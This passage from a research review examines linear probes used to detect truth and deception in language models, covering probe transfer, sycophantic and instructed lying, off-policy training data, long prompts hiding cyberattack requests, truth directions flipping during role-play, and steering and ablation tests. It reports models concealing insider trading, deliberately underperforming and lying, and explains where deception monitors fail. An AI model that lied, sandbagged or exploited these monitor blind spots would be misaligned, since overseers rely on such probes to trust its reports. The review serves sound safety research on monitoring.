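Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that some of a model's directions work for many kinds of truth, some for a few and some for only one. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each dataset and tested it on the others. The datasets cover the five kinds of truth in FLEED (fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional), as well as sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying, where the user has told the model to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie.

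| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | Held-out examples from it | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Kinds of truth in FLEED | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Kinds of truth in FLEED | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Held-out examples from each | About as high as the best single probe |

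Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They also worked on some of three existing tests, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform or lie while playing a role. They failed much more severely on the two new kinds of lying.

The AUROC of about 0.55 for expectation-inverted lying is surprising, because a probe that detected only factual truth should have an AUROC close to 0 on these reversed labels. The result suggests that the instruction to be dishonest changed the model's representation of the statements, or at least the part that the probe uses.

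Truth probes may miss sycophantic lying because, as noted earlier, some of the responses labeled as lies may not be lies. If the model was deferring to an expert, it would represent the user's answer as true, and a truth probe would have no lie to detect. Probes trained on sycophantic lying can identify it, but they may detect only that the user's answer conflicts with the one the model would otherwise have given.

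### Why failed transfer proves little

Ying and colleagues point out that a general direction may exist even when probes trained on one kind of data fail on another. Six made-up activations, each a pair of numbers, show how this can happen. In both kinds of data, A and B, the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second number represents another property, which is perfectly correlated with truth in A but unrelated to it in B. Logistic regression and the difference of means, when trained on A alone, both give weights proportional to (1, 3).

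| Statement | Activation | Sum with weights (1, 3) | Sum with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A, true | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Kind A, false | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Kind B, true | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Kind B, true | (1, −3) | −8 (wrong) | 1 |
| Kind B, false | (−1, 3) | 8 (wrong) | −1 |
| Kind B, false | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |

The probe gets half of the kind B statements wrong, even though the weights (1, 0) would classify all six correctly. Logistic regression without a penalty finds those weights if it trains on both kinds. A researcher who saw only the failed transfer might wrongly conclude that the two kinds share no truth direction.

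A probe trained jointly on several kinds of statement can classify all of them correctly even if the model has no single general notion of truth. Suppose that for one kind of statement, the activations are (1, 0) when it is true and (−1, 0) when it is false, and that for another kind they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four correctly by adding two unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Their joint probe also cannot be detecting factual truth alone, because it has to rank false statements above true ones when the user has asked for dishonesty.

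A better test would leave one kind of truth out of the joint training and then evaluate the probe on it. Liu and colleagues came closer to this in their work with many datasets, because they measured performance on tasks that were not in the training data.

Ying and colleagues found more direct evidence of directions specific to one kind of dataset. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this to get five perpendicular directions. The first had 85% to 100% accuracy on every dataset. After also removing directions shared by only some of the datasets, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes still did well on the kind of dataset they were trained on but were close to chance on the others, so the activations also contained information that was useful for only one kind.

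In another experiment, the researchers removed everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes on what remained. These probes transferred well to some kinds of truth but failed on others, depending on both the kind removed and the kind used for training. This pattern is hard to explain if a model has only one general truth direction plus one specific to each kind.

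### Comparing two directions

Researchers on both sides have used the cosine similarity of two directions as evidence. But this measure counts every entry of an activation equally, even those that hardly vary and so hardly affect a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight it by Σ, which here is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, not of the variation within each class:

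weighted similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For example, the directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The first entry almost completely determines both probes' scores, so they rank examples in nearly the same order.

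Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would do on another dataset by comparing it with a probe trained on that dataset. The weighted similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Two nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence for separate notions of truth. Poulis and colleagues found low cosine similarity between truth directions with and without an added question, which is weak evidence for the same reason, but their transfer tests also show that the question matters.

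The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which partly explains the strong fit. If one probe ranks those examples well and the other gives similar scores, the other must rank them well too. The measure helps explain why transfer works or fails, but it cannot replace a test on new data, because computing it requires a probe trained on labeled examples from the new dataset.

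### Base and chat models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models, using probes trained on every kind of truth in FLEED except the ethical one. On sycophantic lying, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

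Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of lying, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show that one change causes the other. The result also depends on how they fitted the probes. In two Qwen models, the similarity between sycophancy and the other kinds of lying fell only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights. Even an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector, so undoing the effect of post-training would not be enough to produce one.

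### How a truth direction could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on a small one-layer model, of why a program that predicts text would distinguish truth from falsehood. In the model's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. If a text has already placed Chicago in Canada, for instance, its next claim is more likely to be false too, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can make better predictions.

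The small model memorized individual facts in a few training steps, then took much longer to develop a direction separating true statements from false ones. This second phase also improved its predictions. Experiments on full language models fitted the same pattern but don't establish that those models acquired their truth directions this way. Ying and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the explanation extends to several kinds of fact at once.

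### Responses the model did not write

Researchers train many deception probes on off-policy text, which the probed model did not write. For example, they can put a statement into the model's reply and tell the model in the prompt to be honest or dishonest. This way they don't have to wait for the model to lie, but a monitor must work on the model's own, on-policy responses.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used such forced replies to train probes on Gemma-2-9B. Each statement appeared once after an honest prompt and once after a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens, so the probes were trained on text such as "The blue whale is the…", which doesn't show whether the statement would be true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

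With the usual pair of prompts, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate data, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset from those written for particular types of deception raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained enough information to do much better.

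The gap doesn't measure the effect of off-policy text alone, because the training and test data also involved different kinds of deception. The figure of 0.797 is also inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose the best prompts. Still, the choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the facts in the replies. On one dataset, where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374 with the usual prompts and 0.697 with prompts about lying under pressure.

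In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviors and found that moving to a new domain lowered AUROC most for deception.

Probes can also fail to transfer when the model writes all the responses itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B, where the prompt told the model to deceive, with spontaneous deception, where the prompt only gave it a reason to. In the spontaneous case, another language model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

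| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious kind. Alternatively, the probes trained on instructed deception may partly detect the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous cases. The difference was much larger when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous deception identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A few hundred examples of a model lying on request could therefore be poor training data for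 a probe meant to detect unprompted lies.

### Adding examples from the target setting

McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes with as few as 32 examples from the target datasets. They first trained each probe on synthetic messages, then trained it for 20 more passes on the new examples, half of which were high-stakes. Mixing the synthetic and new examples from the start worked slightly less well.

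With enough examples from the target datasets, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the language models that McKenzie and colleagues prompted to do the same task. But they gave the language models no such examples, so the comparison favors the probe.

Once a probe has trained on these examples, its score on the same dataset no longer measures transfer. McKenzie and colleagues could run this experiment on only four of their six datasets, because the other two had no examples set aside for development. One of the four, a set of requests to software tools, is synthetic. The results show that a probe adapts easily to a known setting, but a developer would still need new data to test it in an unfamiliar one.

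### Much longer inputs

A probe can fail when the length of the text changes, even if the subject stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when it followed a request to plan three days in Barcelona. Kramár and colleagues studied a much larger change in length. They trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks in entire collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

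| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over all tokens (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

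Mean pooling missed nearly every long attack because of the dilution described earlier. Attention pooling missed most of them and raised no false alarms on long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness as too many false alarms. Taking the maximum over all tokens can cause too many false alarms. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum avoids both problems.

Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. Neither solution helped as much with attacks that unfold over several messages. The window-based probe missed 26% of these, even though its training data included such conversations.

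### Changes during a conversation

A direction that separates true from false answers at the start of a conversation may reverse before the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with known answers. They read the activation at "Yes" or "No", so they could test both answers to each question, whichever one the model would have given. They then measured

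margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the probe generally separates the answers correctly and negative when it mostly gets them backwards. In the first test, a user declared "opposite day" and asked for false answers, and after a few exchanges the margin was negative.

The probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for rather than which one was correct. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which gave them a direction that worked with and without the opposite-day instruction. They tested this direction on a conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions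 about each conversation's topic.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Correct before the conversation | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is clearer evidence, because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute. Including one unusual context in the training data did not make the probe work in another. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did no better and usually performed worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation.

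The margin reversed both when Lampinen and colleagues replayed existing scripts as if Gemma had taken part and when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. When two models in a script argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. The changes were somewhat smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

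Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play. Ravfogel and colleagues' work with a small model suggests a possible reason for them. If a truth direction developed because it helps to predict what a text will claim next, it may follow what the current speaker would treat as true. A monitor that relies on it could then miss false statements late in a conversation, once the model has taken on a role in which they count as true. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them chosen to draw the model into unusual claims, so it is unknown how often this happens in ordinary use.

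## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can work on many kinds of new material and still detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations and checking whether its output changes. They can add the probe's direction to the activations, which is called steering, or remove that direction from them.

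### Information that is present but unused

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can decode two quantities perfectly even though neither affects the output. The network takes three numbers, computes three hidden numbers from them and combines those into one output. The table uses the inputs 2, 3 and 4.

| Hidden number | What it contains | Value | Weight in the output |
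|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sum of the first two inputs | 5 | 0 |
| Second | Sum of all three inputs | 9 | 1 |
| Third | Third input | 4 | 0 |

The output is 9, and it stays 9 if we change the first hidden number from 5 to 500. The network uses the first two inputs, but only through the second hidden number. A model can therefore use a piece of information without using the copy of it that a probe has found.

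The same thing happens in trained models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from ones trained on ordinary data.

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a model doesn't use the information, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens over the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them did not change the answer.

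### Steering step by step

1. Fit a probe and take its direction, v.
2. Choose a strength, N, which is negative for a push the opposite way.
3. Choose layers and tokens, and replace each activation x there with x + Nv.
4. Let the model compute everything else from the changed activations and write its answer.
5. Compare this with its answer without the push, or with a push the opposite way.

Vectors added at several layers accumulate, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Adding the same vector at seven successive layers can shift the activations at the last layer by seven times that vector, unless the layers in between counteract it.

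### Steering the model's verdict on a statement

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement, in the places their patching experiment had identified. The directions of these shifts came from probes trained on cities or number comparisons, not translations.

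They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe's own score, adding it once turned the average false statement into the average true one. For false statements, they then measured

effect = (D_pushed − D_false)/(D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For example, if D is 0.6 for true statements, −0.4 for false ones and 0.45 for false ones after the push, the effect is 0.85/1 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model calls the pushed false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the effect in the same way. The table averages the two effects.

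| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Both kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the translations, but mass-mean directions had the larger effect in seven of the eight combinations of truth dataset and model. The advantage was large only in the 13B model. In the 70B model, pushing true statements towards "false" worked almost completely with either method.

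*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the strongest 13B result, with effects of 0.88 on false statements and 0.98 on true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original.

The earlier example with six activations, where the mass-mean direction was (2, 0) and the logistic one was (1, −1), helps explain the advantage. Adding the mass-mean direction, which is the difference of means, changes any weighted sum a later layer computes by exactly the average gap in that sum between true and false statements. The logistic direction is only guaranteed to do this for the probe's own sum. If a later layer used only the first entry of the activation, adding (2, 0) would raise its result by 2, the average gap, while adding (1, −1) would raise it by 1.

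The scaling also favors mass-mean directions. Write δ for the difference of means and w for a logistic probe's weights. The scaled push is then

((w·δ)/(w·w)) w

This vector is never longer than δ, and it gets shorter as the angle between w and δ grows. It is 71% as long in the six-activation example and would be a fifth as long with a cosine similarity of 0.2. Part of the mass-mean advantage may therefore come from using a longer vector rather than a better direction. A comparison at equal lengths would separate the effects of length and direction.

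Logistic directions can steer well in other settings. In the experiments on conflicting instructions in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the covariance-corrected mass-mean direction separated the classes best, but steering with it raised the rate of the intended choice only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised the rate to 0.530. This result fits the geometric explanation, because the covariance correction improves classification. It also shows that not every form of mass-mean probing is a safe default for steering.

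### Steering the model's picture of the user

For each user attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had Llama-2-Chat answer each question twice, once with a push towards each of two contrasting groups. They applied the pushes at layers 20 to 29 with a strength of 8. GPT-4 then saw both answers in random order and chose the one more targeted to a given group, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

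They trained "reading probes" with the added sentence ("I think the age of this user is") and "control probes" at the end of the user's message. Both pushes moved the activations the same distance.

| Attribute | Contrasting groups | Control probes | Reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Adolescent, older adult | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | Male, female | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | Some schooling, college and beyond | 1.00 | 0.87 |
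| Socioeconomic status | Low, high | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The control probes succeeded on about 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on about 105, even though the reading probes were two or three points more accurate as classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on activations from many different requests. They also plotted activations from one layer and found that pushing along the reading probe's direction moved the activations outside their natural range, while a suitable push along the control probe's direction did not. Another likely reason is that the control probes were trained at the point where an ordinary answer begins, whereas the reading probes were trained at a point where the model was about to name an attribute.

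Some effects were easy to miss. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its representation of the user was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it falsely claimed there were no direct flights. A user would have no reason to connect this claim with the chatbot's assumptions about their income.

GPT-4 compared the two pushed answers in each pair with each other, not with an answer produced without a push, so the success rates don't show that both pushes worked. If the push towards "adolescent" filled an answer with emojis and the push towards "older adult" did nothing, GPT-4 could still tell the two answers apart.

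### General and specific truth directions

Steering can also test whether a model uses a general truth direction or several specific ones. Ying and colleagues added directions at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

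The 14 directions specific to one dataset changed this by +0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction changed it by −0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. Most of the specific directions helped by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

Ying and colleagues suggest that if the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, it could be useful for detection even though the model doesn't act on it. But their test is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a general truth direction, partly because the test favored specific directions. All the questions were factual, like most of the datasets behind the specific directions, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than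 the general one. The effects were also small, and were mostly on the model's confidence rather than on which answer it preferred.

### Removing a direction

If the model relies on a direction, removing it should make the model worse at something. With v scaled to length 1, the usual method is to replace each activation x with

x − (v·x)v

This sets the weighted sum along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) is an early example of testing whether a model uses information by removing it.

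*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) sets two conditions for a task that tests whether a model uses a property. The task must be impossible without the property, and the model must already do it well. When the property is truth, judging whether statements are true meets the first condition. It is harder to find a task that meets it for user attributes, because a model can answer almost any question without knowing, for example, the user's age.

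Researchers usually remove a random direction as a control. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing the correct word's direction eliminated the word from 99 of 116 answers that had contained it, while removing a random direction of the same size eliminated it from 3. The paper treats this as a check on the method, since removing a word's own direction should remove the word.

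Removal and steering can give different results. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 97% of the time, but the models gave that answer at most about half the time.

Ding and Zhang compared Qwen2.5-7B's next-word probabilities for 30 questions with those for versions that swapped cause and effect. Removing a direction that separated such pairs from the model's activations reduced the difference in probabilities by 96%, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Pushing the activations along the separating direction did not reliably change the model's "Yes" or "No", but copying the whole activation from a matched question corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

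Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, but that the direction does not control the answer by itself. In one of their controls, LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the label, reduced the difference by only 22%. The direction therefore probably carries something besides the answer, which may account for some of the 96%.

If removing a property from the model's activations has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the property. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular truth directions, so a model that loses one might use another. Later parts of the model can also offset the effect of a removal. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the model's preference for the right verdict, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the first neuron also removes this response, so the preference falls by only 7.

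In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found such counterweights in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could affect, 52 counteracted them, and this effect shrank steadily as the neurons' signal weakened.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a value to zero is not always neutral. They measure any change to a neuron on the scale

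λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the neuron's new value, m is the midpoint between its values for a statement and for the opposite one, and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the original's. With no change, λ is 1. It is 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite statement's value. If a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false version, setting it to zero gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2. This does not just remove the signal but makes the statement look more false than the false version. Replacing the value with the midpoint avoids the problem, and the same applies to the weighted sum along a probe's direction.

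### Effects the model would never produce on its own

Adding a large amount to an activation can change the model's answers through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one entry of an activation is always 1 for adolescents and −1 for adults, and the only later neuron that uses it switches on when the entry is above 5. A probe could read age from this entry perfectly, but the neuron would always be off. Adding 8 to the entry would switch the neuron on and change the model's answers, although age normally never affects them through this neuron.

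Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of an activation can work through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless or misleading, depending on how later layers respond to those activations.

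The main safeguard is to keep the push within natural variation. Marks and Tegmark's scaling does this for a single push, but Bayat Makou and colleagues added the vector at two tokens in each of seven layers, so the total may have been several times the natural difference. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked this by comparing the changed activations with ordinary ones. The changed activations differed in length from the originals by no more than about 10%, which was within the natural range.

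Testing pushes of several strengths also helps. Chen and colleagues found that stronger pushes towards high socioeconomic status led the chatbot to recommend steadily more expensive cars and apartments. A gradual rise like this is less likely to come from a dormant neuron suddenly switching on. Removing the entry is another check. In the example with the threshold, removal would change nothing, showing that the model did not use the entry.

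Any push may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the property. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of social events in a model's stories by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. At the highest strength, the probe's direction raised the rate by 34 points relative to the random push, and the opposite push lowered it by 25. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some models drifted noticeably towards English under random pushes. An effect should therefore count only if it is clearly larger than that of random directions of the same length, preferably several.

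Automatic scores can also rise when the text is broken. With one setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the score doubled to 0.276, but 98% of the replies were repetition loops.

### Steering truth with a direction for probable text

Marks and Tegmark's results for likely text, in the last row of their table, show that successful steering is not enough to establish that a direction represents truth. Probes trained on this text were poor truth probes, yet the mass-mean direction steered surprisingly well. In the 13B model, its effect was 0.70 on false statements and 0.54 on true ones. Marks and Tegmark describe this direction as weaker than the truth directions, but it had larger effects than the truth direction trained on both kinds of number comparison (0.26 and 0.53).

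They suggest that the direction may have worked because truth and probability are closely correlated in affirmative translations. Negated translations, where the correlation is negative, would be a good test. If the push worked by making a statement seem probable, it should raise the model's confidence in TRUE much less on these statements, or even lower it. A push along a real truth direction should still raise it. Marks and Tegmark steered only on affirmative translations and did not try random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on truth.

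Another control checks whether steering favors correct answers in particular. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how much steering changes the probability of correct words with how much it changes that of random words. If both rise equally, steering has changed the model's output in general and not its treatment of truth.

### Judges that reward stereotypes

GPT-4 may have relied on a stereotype when it judged which answer was "more targeted" to a female user. If so, Chen and colleagues' success rates would show that steering makes the model's answers more stereotypical, but not that the model gives real women such answers.

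In a likely example from their published answers, a chatbot pushed towards "some schooling" explained DNA with emojis and a "big kid" passing a message to a "little kid", and explained supply and demand with toys. An adult who left school early would probably not want such an answer. The "some schooling" group includes elementary school pupils, so the education direction may partly represent being a child. To test this, researchers could push the chatbot along the education direction and have a judge guess the user's age from its answers.

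Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticize Chen and colleagues' training data for conveying attributes mostly through stereotypes. They trained their own probes on introductions that either stated the attribute, such as "I am a 16-year-old", or gave no information about it. When the conversation turned to topics stereotypical of another group, steering with these probes moved the model's representation of the user back towards the stated identity. This makes it less likely that steering depends on stereotypes in the training data, although such a probe could be detecting little more than the stated words.

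Some outcomes can be measured without a judge, such as the price of a recommended car or whether the chatbot mentions direct flights. The most useful test would compare the model's answers after a push along the probe's direction with its answers to users who state their age, gender or income. If the push changes an answer the way such a statement does, it probably reproduces something the model does on its own. In that case, removing the direction should make the answers to different groups more alike. Chen and colleagues report neither test.

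## Whether what the probe reads is a belief

Steering can show that a model uses what a probe's direction represents, but that may not be a belief. For example, steering along Marks and Tegmark's direction for probable text also changed their models' judgments of whether translations were correct. To count as a belief, a representation has to play roughly the same role in the model that beliefs play in a person.

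### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein turn this idea into four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The table's last column gives, for each criterion, something that could meet it without being a belief.

| Criterion | Requirement | Reason | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly correct on statements the model should know | True beliefs help to explain why the model performs well | "True and easy to verify online" |
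| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and do not depend on wording | The model should view the world in roughly one way | "True in the Sherlock Holmes stories" |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works on every subject | Researchers can then read beliefs they did not already know | "Contains the word *not*" |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write | Beliefs guide action | "Likely to appear in text" |

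The accuracy requirement applies only to statements the model is likely to be right about. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter would start with statements about whether it is raining, which the speaker almost certainly gets right, rather than statements about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given what the model has read, because someone who controls the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do.

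Coherence requires a probe's readings to agree on sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also requires the probe to work on statements built from simpler ones. A probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and". The early truth probes did not meet this requirement for negated statements. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe would also pass if its readings followed any consistent story.

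Uniformity is the most practical of the four criteria. If the truth direction pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, a model might still track truth in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods could change whether a representation counts as uniform. For example, compound sentences are easier to decode in later layers, so a rule that predicted the right layer for each sentence could make a scattered representation uniform enough to use.

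To illustrate use, they imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start to recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. This is harder to test than grammar. Changing "people" from plural to singular should simply make the model write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. A new false belief makes an honest adviser's advice worse, but it may lead a deceiver to tell the truth by accident.

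### All four criteria on attention heads

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. A probe on one head reads what that head computes, whereas the residual stream mixes the outputs of all heads up to that point.

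Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. This is plausible if a few heads carry information about truth that the residual stream mixes with other information.

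Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The uniformity result is open to the same doubt as Ying and colleagues' joint probes, because a direction found by training on many subjects may combine several narrower ones. Moderate coherence is a more serious problem, because if a probe gives different readings for two wordings of the same claim, it is unclear which reading is the model's belief.

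### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that any such test could succeed. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued in 2022 that a basic language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts which words come next. On this view, a representation of truth would be at most a by-product of the statistics of text.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it helps. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a model that distinguishes true claims from false ones, as it was for Ravfogel and colleagues' small model. An online version of their earlier paper, *still no lie detector for llms*, opens with a parable by Scott Alexander that makes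 a similar point. One angel admires human chemists for realizing that some levels of understanding are beyond them. Another objects that the chemists haven't truly realized this and are only relating their own thought-forms mechanically.

The reply removes an objection but is not evidence that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that models may have no representation that meets their criteria, in which case it would not be very useful to say that they believe things. They also set aside the question of whether a model's words refer to anything outside text, which is another source of doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein take a broader approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining whether a model's internal states count as representations under several philosophical theories and whether the model has stable dispositions to act. Probes are mainly relevant to the first question.

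### Properties that coincide with truth

Truth labels are reliable only for settled, unambiguous claims, and many properties coincide with truth on such claims. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true and easily verifiable online", "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". The first two rows of the table are typical of the training data for truth probes, and the last two show cases where the properties no longer coincide.

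| Claim | True | Widely believed | True and easy to verify online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago is in Canada | No | No | No |
| A popular myth, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | No |
| A correct claim about a village baker in 1650, recorded in one unpublished letter | Yes | No | No |

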